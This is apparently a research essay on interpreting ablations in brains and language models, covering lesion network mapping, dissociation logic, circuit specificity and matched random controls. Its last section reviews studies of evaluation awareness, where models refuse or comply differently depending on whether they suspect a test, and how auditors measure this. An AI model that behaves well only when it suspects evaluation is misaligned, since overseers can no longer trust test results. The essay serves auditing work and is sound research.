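Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the whole procedure reduces to a simple sum. Let C be a table of the average connectivity between every pair of brain regions in the healthy group. For lesions that each cover one region,

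map value at region r = sum over patients of C(lesioned region, r)

Every study that uses the same healthy scans adds up rows of the same table. If the lesions are spread widely enough, the sum approaches the total of all the rows, which is large for regions strongly connected to the rest of the brain.

Suppose a hub has a connectivity of 0.6 with each of three other regions, which have a connectivity of only 0.1 with one another. One symptom follows lesions in regions 1 and 2, and another follows lesions in regions 2 and 3. Mapping each symptom by averaging the connectivity of its two lesioned regions gives the hub a value of 0.6 in both maps and the unlesioned region a value of 0.1. A researcher could conclude that both symptoms arise from the hub, but this result follows from the connectivity values alone and would be the same for any two of the three regions.

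### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Published maps look alike. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 of them and found that parts of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74%. Seventy-eight of the maps significantly resembled the row totals of the healthy connectivity table. The researchers also moved lesions that had disrupted patients' sense of controlling their own actions to random positions 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.75 with the original, and 0.84 when the locations were completely random.

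Doctors want to use these maps to choose where to stimulate the brain. More than 200 published studies and at least seven clinical trials have relied on the method, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. Luca Cocchi, one of van den Heuvel's coauthors, told the magazine that the method was probably not salvageable. Boes replied that the problem was already known and that researchers could address it by using well-matched comparison groups and testing whether the maps predict symptoms in new patients.

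Some of the critique's claims are stronger than its data support. The average correlation between published maps, ignoring sign, was 0.40. Two maps correlated at that level share only about 16% of their variation, so they are far from identical. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also report that nine basic properties of the connectivity table explain 93% of the variation within a map, and infer that the maps contain no substantive information about particular diseases. But the maps could combine those nine properties in proportions that depend on the disease.

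The defenders rely mainly on specificity tests, which compare the lesions behind one symptom with lesions behind others. Askham (2026) reported in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data and concluded that their findings were specific to each condition. Siddiqi complained that the critics had not applied such tests. Van den Heuvel answered that no additional test can overcome the method's reliance on a single table. His group had simulated the usual combination of tests and found that lesion sets with only modest overlap nearly always passed. Passing may therefore show little more than that the lesions are not scattered at random.

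Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions around the brain 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and kept only the voxels where the real map exceeded the random ones. The test requires stronger evidence in hubs because hubs score highly wherever the lesions fall. Some regions passed for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, but none did for migraine, a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or artificial lesions.

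These results show that the method can sometimes detect more than the structure of the table, but they are weaker evidence of hidden networks. The map for visual deficits highlighted the visual cortex, where damage is already known to impair vision. The migraine data included only 11 locations, so the method could have missed a real network. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also used random lesions as a baseline, and 70 of 78 maps did not stand out from it even at a lenient threshold.

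Prediction should be a fairer test of lesion network mapping, but the evidence is mixed. Boes says that his laboratory often predicts symptoms better with the maps than without them, while Askham cites a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict deficits after stroke. Even a map specific to one symptom would not establish cause. Hirabayashi (2026) points out in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* that the method uses correlations, so it can't determine which part of a network causes the symptom or whether doctors should stimulate or suppress that part. Hirabayashi proposes treating the maps as hypotheses and testing them in animals first.

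### What carries over to models

An auditor chooses which components to ablate, so the layout of arteries doesn't determine which ones fail together, as it does in the brain. But a rigid selection rule can have the same effect. If an auditor only ever ablates whole layers, a head that has nothing to do with refusal gets the same score as an important head in the same layer. Ablating the top 10, 20 and 30 components on some ranking has a similar flaw, because the first 10 are always ablated together. In the example with areas A and B, the right answer could be recovered because five patients had damage to B alone. An auditor can create such cases by ablating random subsets, so that each component is sometimes ablated while those usually ablated with it are left intact.

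Lesion size also matters. Ablating more components usually does more harm, and removing even one component can be a large lesion if it writes a large vector to the residual stream. Auditors can control for size by comparing components whose removal changes the stream by similar amounts. Mah and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a component may write a large vector because later layers depend on the information it carries, in which case adjusting for size would hide some of its real effect.

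Removing one head's output leaves everything else in the residual stream, so it doesn't cut passing signals as a white-matter stroke does. Ablating a direction in the stream is much closer to such a stroke because it removes whatever any earlier component wrote along that direction, including signals used for other behaviours. Heads that copy information between token positions raise a milder version of the problem. If ablating such a head stops refusals, the deficit may come from losing a computation in the head itself, but the head may only relay a result that another component computed.

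The dispute over lesion network mapping suggests a further check for auditors who look for a safety mechanism by tracing which components connect most strongly to the ones they have ablated. They should run the same procedure on randomly chosen components, because a few well-connected parts of the model could appear in every result.

Mah and colleagues' use of invented deficits is the remedy most worth copying. Suppose an auditor has ablated several hundred sets of heads and recorded the refusal rate each time. The auditor can keep the sets but replace the measured rates with invented ones, such as a rate that halves whenever the set includes one particular head. If the analysis fails to identify that head, its results on the real data deserve little trust. The auditor can repeat this test for every head without running the model again. Some invented deficits should depend on two heads, either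 of which is enough to preserve the behaviour, because an analysis that handles single causes well may still fail on these.

Invented refusal rates test only the choice of ablations and the statistics. They contain no remote disruption, so they can't show whether an auditor would detect it. To test that, the auditor has to build the cause of the deficit into a copy of the model, as Liu and Chen did with their planted pathways. One planted component could carry information that a behaviour needs, and another could write only a constant that a later unit is calibrated to receive. Ablating either would cause a deficit, and the auditor would know in advance that the first was local loss and the second was remote disruption.

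## Telling general damage from a specific deficit

An ablation that stops a model from refusing harmful requests may also damage its grammar, arithmetic and knowledge. If so, the lost refusals are weak evidence about how the model refuses. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when a patient fails a test, so they give each patient several tests and compare patients with different lesions.

### Single and double dissociation

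A lesion produces a single dissociation if it impairs one ability and spares another. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites patients with damage confined to the brain's language areas. These patients have serious trouble with language but can still do arithmetic and work out what other people are thinking.

A single dissociation rules out damage that affects every ability equally, but it can occur without separate systems if one task is harder than the other. Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource, such as attention, and one needs 80 units while the other needs 40. A lesion that leaves 60 units abolishes the harder task and spares the easier one.

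A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite pattern:

| Patient | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 85 |

Suppose both scores depended on one resource, and having more of it never lowered a score. Patient 1's better score on A would then mean that patient 1 had more of it than patient 2. Patient 1 should therefore do at least as well as patient 2 on B, but does much worse, so one resource can't explain both scores.

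The argument works only if each patient beats the other on one task. Suppose patient 1 had scored 50 on A and 90 on B, and patient 2 had scored 40 on A and 10 on B. Each patient's weaker task would be different, but patient 1 would have the better score on both, so different amounts of one resource could explain the results.

A double dissociation doesn't establish that separate parts of the brain perform the two tasks, though researchers often infer this. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by damaging a small neural network with no separate modules. Tasks also combine many processes, so two tasks can share nearly all of them and still dissociate because of a single step that only one task uses. And anyone who tests hundreds of patients on dozens of tasks will find some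 crossed pairs by chance. An auditor who searches through hundreds of ablations has the same problem and should retest any striking pair on new prompts.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that ran early home computers and Atari consoles. They simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

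Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. If removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only Space Invaders, the two results would form a perfect double dissociation, in a system with no noise and no ability to heal.

No transistor on the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the missing transistor carried out. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor grossly misleading, and doubt that the pattern of failures would hold for other games.

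Selectivity depends on which tasks the researcher compares. Suppose ablating a head stops refusals but leaves arithmetic and trivia intact. The head may detect requests for instructions, which neither of the other tasks involves. A better comparison would include harmless requests for instructions, and requests that the model should decline for other reasons, such as missing information. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. An auditor can get closer to this with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

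### Six tasks and their circuits

Li and Subramani tested specificity, which is how much more an ablation harms the target behaviour than unrelated ones. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of a science exam. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3-4B.

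They needed a circuit for each task. Patching every component separately would have been slow, so they estimated its effect from gradients:

score = (activation on the corrupted prompt − activation on the clean prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the log-probability of the right answer responds to a small change in the activation. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages this gradient over five points between the two prompts, while relevance patching (RelP) calculates it with modified rules.

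For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these sets. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

Removing that many components would harm almost any task. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of components and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and defined

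necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 100%, falls to 80% without the random set and falls to 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6. To measure specificity they compared circuits with each other:

specificity gap = drop on a task without its own circuit − average drop on it without each of the other five circuits

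All the experiments were repeated with individual MLP neurons as the components. The table gives averages over the models and tasks, except for reuse, which is a median. Reuse is the share of one example's top components that belong to the task's circuit.

| Components | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
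| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. The average RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

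Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred across examples. When Li and Subramani kept only neurons that appeared in at least 85% of examples, necessity fell from about 0.5 to between 0.05 and 0.19. The indirect-object task was also an exception to this specificity, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

Li and Subramani found a likely reason for that exception when they used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features that most indirect-object examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example. An auditor who keeps only the features that recur across harmful requests could likewise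 find those that represent the form of a request and miss those that trigger refusal.

The mean-ablation check replaced each component's output with its average over the task's corrupted prompts. Accuracy drops under zero-ablation and mean-ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, so the lack of specificity does not come from using zeros. But the check can't show how much of any drop comes from remote disruption, because replacing dozens of components with their averages at once can also push a model off-distribution.

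### Why the circuits overlap

Researchers can measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method changed a circuit more than the choice of task did.

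Much of the overlap follows from the circuits' size. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components under EAP-IG included an average of 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two sets of 20 blocks out of 26 must share at least 14. Removing nearly all the MLP blocks would probably wreck most abilities and leave at most a small specificity gap.

The random control has the same problem. If a circuit contains 20 of 26 MLP blocks, only six remain outside it, too few for a random control set of the same size. In all five models, the average EAP-IG selection included more than half of the MLP blocks. The necessity scores for these circuits may therefore partly reflect the removal of more MLP blocks than any control could remove.

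Size does not fully explain the results, though. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into the components they shared and those that only one contained. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The test can therefore evidently detect a task-specific set of components when one exists.

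In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task. These look like general-purpose parts. Li and Subramani add that sharing may be a real feature of how models work, since a model that reuses operations can apply them to new tasks.

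### Language units and random units

AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They treated each number in the stream at each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The "language units" were those whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences than for invented words.

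Given "The quick brown fox", every model tested normally continued "jumps over the lazy dog". After the top 1% of language units were ablated, the five models shown produced gibberish, and one of them mostly repeated the word "fool". After the same number of random units were ablated, four of the five gave the usual ending and the fifth ended with "lamb". Across ten models, ablating even 0.125% of the units substantially harmed performance on three language tests when those were language units, but did very little harm when they were random.

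Gibberish is hard to interpret because a language model performs every task by producing text. A model that has lost its knowledge of grammar and a model whose later layers have broken down can produce the same nonsense, and both will fail tests of arithmetic, honesty and refusal. A smaller lesion can be more informative. Ablating 0.1% of neurons in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model described earlier impaired language tasks but hardly affected others.

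The method also gave less consistent results outside language. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used it to look for units specialised for reasoning, ablating the units it found did significantly more harm than ablating random units in only three of ten models. The same was true in four models for units specialised for reasoning about other people's thoughts.

### What to match besides number

A matched random control ablates randomly chosen components that match the ones under test in number, type and depth. It accounts for the harm expected from removing that much of the model anywhere. AlKhamissi and colleagues matched their random units in number. Li and Subramani matched theirs in number and type, but not depth.

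The effect of a lesion can depend heavily on its depth. Roll and colleagues zeroed weights in one layer at a time in five models with about a billion parameters each. They found that lesions in the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect on the models' language. A random control that falls mostly in those layers would therefore make almost any set of early components look important.

Even a control matched in all three respects may differ from the target in the size of its output. Suppose nine heads in a layer each write a vector of length 1 and a tenth writes a constant vector of length 20. Zeroing the tenth could break the model even if that head carries no information, while a random head from the same layer would nearly always be one of the nine that can be zeroed harmlessly. Language units could differ from random units in output size too, since a unit that responds strongly to sentences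 may also have unusually large values.

The auditor should choose control ablations that change the residual stream about as much as the target ablation does. Later components may still depend much more on one direction than on another, so the auditor should also match the ablations' downstream influence. One way to measure this influence is the increase in next-token loss on ordinary text without harmful requests. If two ablations raise this loss equally but only one stops refusals, general damage is a poor explanation for the difference.

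When no other component has as much influence as the target, the auditor can ablate the target only partly, moving its output some of the way towards the replacement until the general harm is the same as for the controls. This matching can overcorrect and hide part of the target's real effect, as correcting for lesion size can in brain mapping.

The number of random control sets also matters. With only three, a target chosen at random would do more harm than all of them up to one time in four. Reducing that probability to the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 random sets.

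Ablating random components also doesn't test the search that chose the target. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An auditor could run the search used to choose the target on an untrained copy of the model, and should doubt the method if it finds an equally convincing refusal circuit there.

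### Artificial aphasias

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, and its symptoms differ between patients. Roll and colleagues looked for the same symptoms in damaged language models, so they could compare kinds of harm as well as amounts. They took one of seven weight matrices in a layer (four from attention and three from the MLP block) and zeroed between a quarter and all of its weights. Another language model then checked the outputs for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words or unclear meaning.

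Attention and MLP lesions caused at least one symptom in nearly the same share of responses (56.8% and 59.4%, respectively). But MLP lesions more often caused vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention lesions tended to affect fluency and the form of words. This difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms overall. That comparison comes close to matching lesions on downstream influence, although they say their controls don't match it perfectly in every model and layer.

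Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the texts from human speakers, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the models' outputs and 45.2% of the human texts. Looping may be a common way for a damaged model to fail, and always choosing the most probable next word, as these models did, can make it worse. An auditor who only counts refusals would record a loop as a lost refusal, or as a successful refusal if the model keeps repeating "I cannot".

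Other studies report closer parallels with patients. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) argues in its title that lesioned models reproduce clinical types of aphasia. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that particular lesions could match the naming errors of individual stroke survivors, except that the models too rarely substituted a word that sounded like the right one. Roll and colleagues also searched for lesions that resembled types of human aphasia and found some, but the full symptom patterns differed greatly. Some resemblance is easy to find among thousands of lesions. Roll and colleagues treat a lesion as a stress test of the model rather than a measurement of what the damaged part normally does.

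### Single-purpose neurons

If heads and MLP blocks are too coarse for specific ablations, neurons might be a better choice. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many of them each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several concepts into each neuron.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He thinks neurons often grow from one job into related ones, as when one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". He calls the essay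 a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on where you set the thresholds.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found that most neurons in another Qwen model had a single or clearly dominant role, though some had mixed roles. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model does the same thing for unrelated inputs. It promotes "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of a Gospel.

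Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

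Even if Cammarata is right, ablating a neuron with one function can harm several behaviours. Removing the "John" neuron, for example, could affect answers about both software and the Bible. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that different examples of a task rely on different neurons, and suggests that refusal need not depend on a small, fixed set of neurons.

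The argument also has little bearing on directions in the residual stream, the usual targets in work on refusal. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream, though not in the neurons. Ablating a direction in the stream could therefore remove parts of several unrelated signals.

### Selective remote disruption

It is tempting to assume that remote disruption always causes widespread damage, so that a specific deficit must be local loss. A small extension of the earlier toy model shows otherwise. Suppose one later unit produces refusals and another does arithmetic:

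refusal = ReLU(4 + t − 3)

arithmetic = ReLU(4 + s − 3)

Here t is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and s labels a sum in the same way. A different constant component supplies the 4 in each line. Zeroing the refusal constant stops refusals and leaves arithmetic intact, and zeroing the arithmetic constant does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, and ablating random components elsewhere in the model might do no harm. Yet neither constant carries information about the input, so both deficits are remote disruption. The double dissociation does show that refusal and arithmetic depend on different parts, but those parts include the later units, which nobody ablated.

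Later layers in real models can also respond very selectively to a disturbance. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. A selective change in behaviour can therefore depend on how later layers respond to the size of a disturbance, and need not mean that the direction represents the behaviour. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results don't show how often an ablation would have them by accident.

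Specificity and the source of a deficit are therefore separate questions:

| Source of the deficit | Mainly refusal suffers | Many behaviours suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Local loss | A head that signals that a request is harmful | An early block that works out what words mean |
| Remote disruption | A constant that only the refusal unit needs | A constant that sets the scale for every later layer |

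Comparing tasks can show an auditor whether an ablation causes general damage or a specific deficit, but not whether the ablated component performs the computation itself or its removal disrupts components elsewhere. An auditor who dismissed every component with general effects would also dismiss an early block that works out what words mean, even though the model needs those meanings to recognise a harmful request.

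## Ablation evidence on refusal and evaluation awareness

An auditor can suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it then refuses fewer harmful requests. If it does, the awareness may have caused some refusals, but the intervention may also have removed a refusal signal directly or disrupted later layers.

### Steering awareness up and down

Most of the evidence comes from steering. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used another language model to mark passages that raised the possibility of a test. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell these passages from ordinary reasoning with 93% to 95% accuracy, and edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the direction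 the probe had found. After the weakening edit, none of the models' outputs for a sample of 100 harmful requests mentioned being tested.

To measure compliance, they wrote 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had two versions, one naming a real institution and the other naming an obviously invented one. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model carried out.

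| Model | Institution | Unmodified | Less awareness | More awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Qwen3 carried out twice as many real tasks when it was less aware of being evaluated, which looks like the case auditors fear. The other two models carried out fewer. Awareness can evidently make some models more careful and others less careful, perhaps because the less careful ones treat the task as an exercise with no consequences.

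The Qwen3 result is also odd. If awareness restrained the model, increasing it should have reduced compliance, but compliance rose slightly then too. The rise on real tasks was only about three tasks in 150, so it may be chance. Still, one of the edits may have worked by disrupting the model. The experiment compares the edits only with the unmodified model and not with an equally large edit in a random direction, so it cannot rule this out. The scoring could also hide disruption because it counts any non-empty tool call as compliance, so a model too damaged to write one would appear to have refused.

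Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often when it recognised an evaluation. Steering made the model write code as if it were deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned always means a test. They built the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the new habit. This is good evidence that steering can work through awareness. But they had deliberately tied type hints to awareness, whereas refusal in an ordinary model has other causes.

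### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on how the company tested the model, includes evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment. According to Feng and colleagues, Anthropic derived one of the card's steering directions from a single pair of contrasting prompts and found fewer refusals under steering.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that when Anthropic inhibited the model's representations of evaluation awareness, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). Results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic suggested that the deployed model might take part in misuse more often than its tests indicate. It also suggested that wondering about a test may be one way the model recognises misuse, in which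 case it would recognise misuse the same way in deployment.

If Anthropic's second suggestion is right, the deficit is local loss, but the model's good behaviour under test is still a fair guide to its behaviour in deployment. Showing that awareness supports refusal is therefore not enough to infer a gap between test and deployment. An auditor also has to know how often the model suspects a test when real users make similar requests.

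Inhibition may not remove the awareness either. According to thezvi, steering reduced what the model wrote about being tested but, in at least some measurements, had little impact on awareness it did not express. A model's written output can be a poor guide to what it recognises. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% of cases versus 11.0%) but identified evaluations more often when asked after the interaction (45.5% versus 12.5%).

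### Measuring awareness that a model does not mention

Those figures appear in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether activations can reveal unspoken awareness. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol shows, for each prompt, whether the model thought it was being tested. They then tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of method, but none reliably predicted the symbol from earlier activations. The model used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge exam but only 5.0% of prompts from one set of harmful requests, so the experiment is better evidence about recognising exam questions than about recognising safety tests.

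*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that, in six models, probe scores correlated only weakly with what the models wrote about being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four models it was no stronger than a random direction's. Strong steering also made one model return empty answers. A drop in probe score is therefore weak evidence that an intervention removed awareness, and a change in behaviour under strong steering may only reflect damage to the model.

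A direction that affects awareness may also have other effects. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits a steering direction into a part for recognising the situation and a part for choosing how to act. Steering with one version of the recognition part made a specially trained model behave more as it did under test, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned tests. An auditor who steers with both parts together cannot tell whether a change in recognition caused the change in behaviour.

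### Ablating the neurons behind awareness

Feng and colleagues ablated neurons, mainly in QwQ-32B, to separate these possibilities. They collected the model's reasoning on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require tools, and had another language model mark the sentences that expressed suspicion of a test. They then ranked all 1,769,472 MLP neurons by how much their activity differed between the marked sentences and the rest of the same reasoning. During the ablation, they held each selected neuron at its average value from the unmarked text at every token. This removes the activity that accompanies awareness but keeps the neuron's usual contribution.

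Before ablation, the models mentioned testing in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. With 5,000 neurons ablated, they did so in at most 1.4%. Scores on science questions, mathematics and following instructions did not fall much even with 30,000 neurons ablated, so general damage must have been fairly small, although these tests used only 100 questions and two runs each.

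Refusals also fell, but not in proportion to mentions of testing. Ablating 1,000 neurons on AgentHarm greatly reduced the mentions and left refusals almost unchanged. Steering in the style of Hua and colleagues lowered refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%, while mentions of testing fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Ablating 10,000 neurons gave nearly the same refusal rate, 22.3%, but reduced mentions to 1.5%. An auditor who had seen only the steering result might have attributed the drop in refusals to reduced evaluation awareness, even though the model was still mentioning tests.

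### The matched random control

Feng and colleagues used SorryBench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, to check whether the missing text explained the fall in refusals. They kept about 1,200 cases in which QwQ did not mention a test in either the clean run or the ablated run. With 30,000 neurons ablated, the refusal rate in these cases fell from 0.565 to 0.464. Ablating the same number of random neurons in the same layers gave a rate of 0.545.

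The table gives the change from the clean run at each size. The figures for random neurons follow from the differences the researchers report.

| Neurons ablated | Awareness neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| 5,000 | −0.031 | −0.017 |
| 10,000 | −0.055 | −0.014 |
| 20,000 | −0.093 | +0.004 |
| 30,000 | −0.101 | −0.020 |

These cases had no awareness text to remove, so something else must have caused the fall. At 5,000 neurons, random ablation produced more than half of it. At the larger sizes, ablating the awareness neurons clearly had a larger effect than ablating random ones, so the number of ablated neurons does not fully explain the fall.

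The control has two weaknesses. First, the researchers excluded questions on which the awareness ablation produced a mention of testing, but did not do the same for the random ablation, where 5% to 9% of runs mention a test. These runs usually end in refusal, so the control's refusal rate may be slightly too high and the gap of 0.081 slightly too large. Second, the random neurons match the awareness neurons in number and depth, but not in how much ablating them changes the residual stream. They come from outside the 50,000 neurons most associated with awareness and may be less active on harmful requests.

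Results from a probe for evaluation awareness also suggest broad disturbance. On prompts alone, before any reasoning, ablating 30,000 random neurons lowered the probe's score 54% as much as ablating the awareness neurons did. On sentences about testing, the figure was only 12%. The researchers suggest that ablating so many neurons may disturb the residual stream generally, including along the direction the probe reads.

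### Three routes from the ablation to refusal

Ablating awareness neurons could reduce refusals by removing awareness text that would have influenced the answer, by weakening unspoken awareness, or by changing what the neurons write along a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found earlier that refusal in ordinary chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. Feng and colleagues estimated such a direction at each layer by comparing prompts QwQ nearly always refuses with prompts it nearly always answers.

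They then repeated the ablation while preserving each MLP block's output along this direction. If the ordinary ablation changes the output by a vector Δ, and r is the refusal direction with length 1, the new change is

preserved change = Δ − (r · Δ) r

The subtraction leaves every other part of the change in place, so any difference in refusals between the two ablations comes from the component along r.

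With 10,000 neurons ablated, the refusal rate on SorryBench fell from 0.597 to 0.540. Preserving the refusal component raised it to 0.573, recovering 0.033 of the 0.057 lost, or 57%. The researchers divided the remaining loss according to whether the clean run had mentioned a test. The table shows each share, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Neurons ablated | Fall in refusal rate | Awareness text | Write along the refusal direction | Unresolved |
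|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.031 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 51% (0 to 97) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 57% (35 to 83) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 0.093 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 48% (31 to 64) | 47% (32 to 63) |

We can learn very little from the row for 5,000 neurons because its intervals are so wide. The estimates also depend on the choice of refusal direction. With one direction for the whole model instead of one per layer, the direct write's share was 35% and 55% at the two larger sizes.

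The small share for awareness text agrees with work by Knecht and colleagues, which Donnelly and colleagues cite as finding at most small effects from adding or removing such text. But another experiment by Feng and colleagues leaves some doubt. They kept QwQ's reasoning up to its first mention of a test and ablated the neurons only from that point on. Refusals fell by no more than 0.022. The text may have been enough to sustain the refusals, or QwQ might have refused these requests anyway, since it refused about 95% of them without ablation.

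The direct write is the best candidate for local loss. Neurons that point strongly along the refusal direction were four to six times as common among the awareness neurons as among random ones, though they made up only 111 of the 30,000 in the set. A small minority of the "awareness" neurons therefore seem to help produce refusal as well. For this part of the deficit, an auditor would be wrong to conclude that QwQ had refused because it recognised a test.

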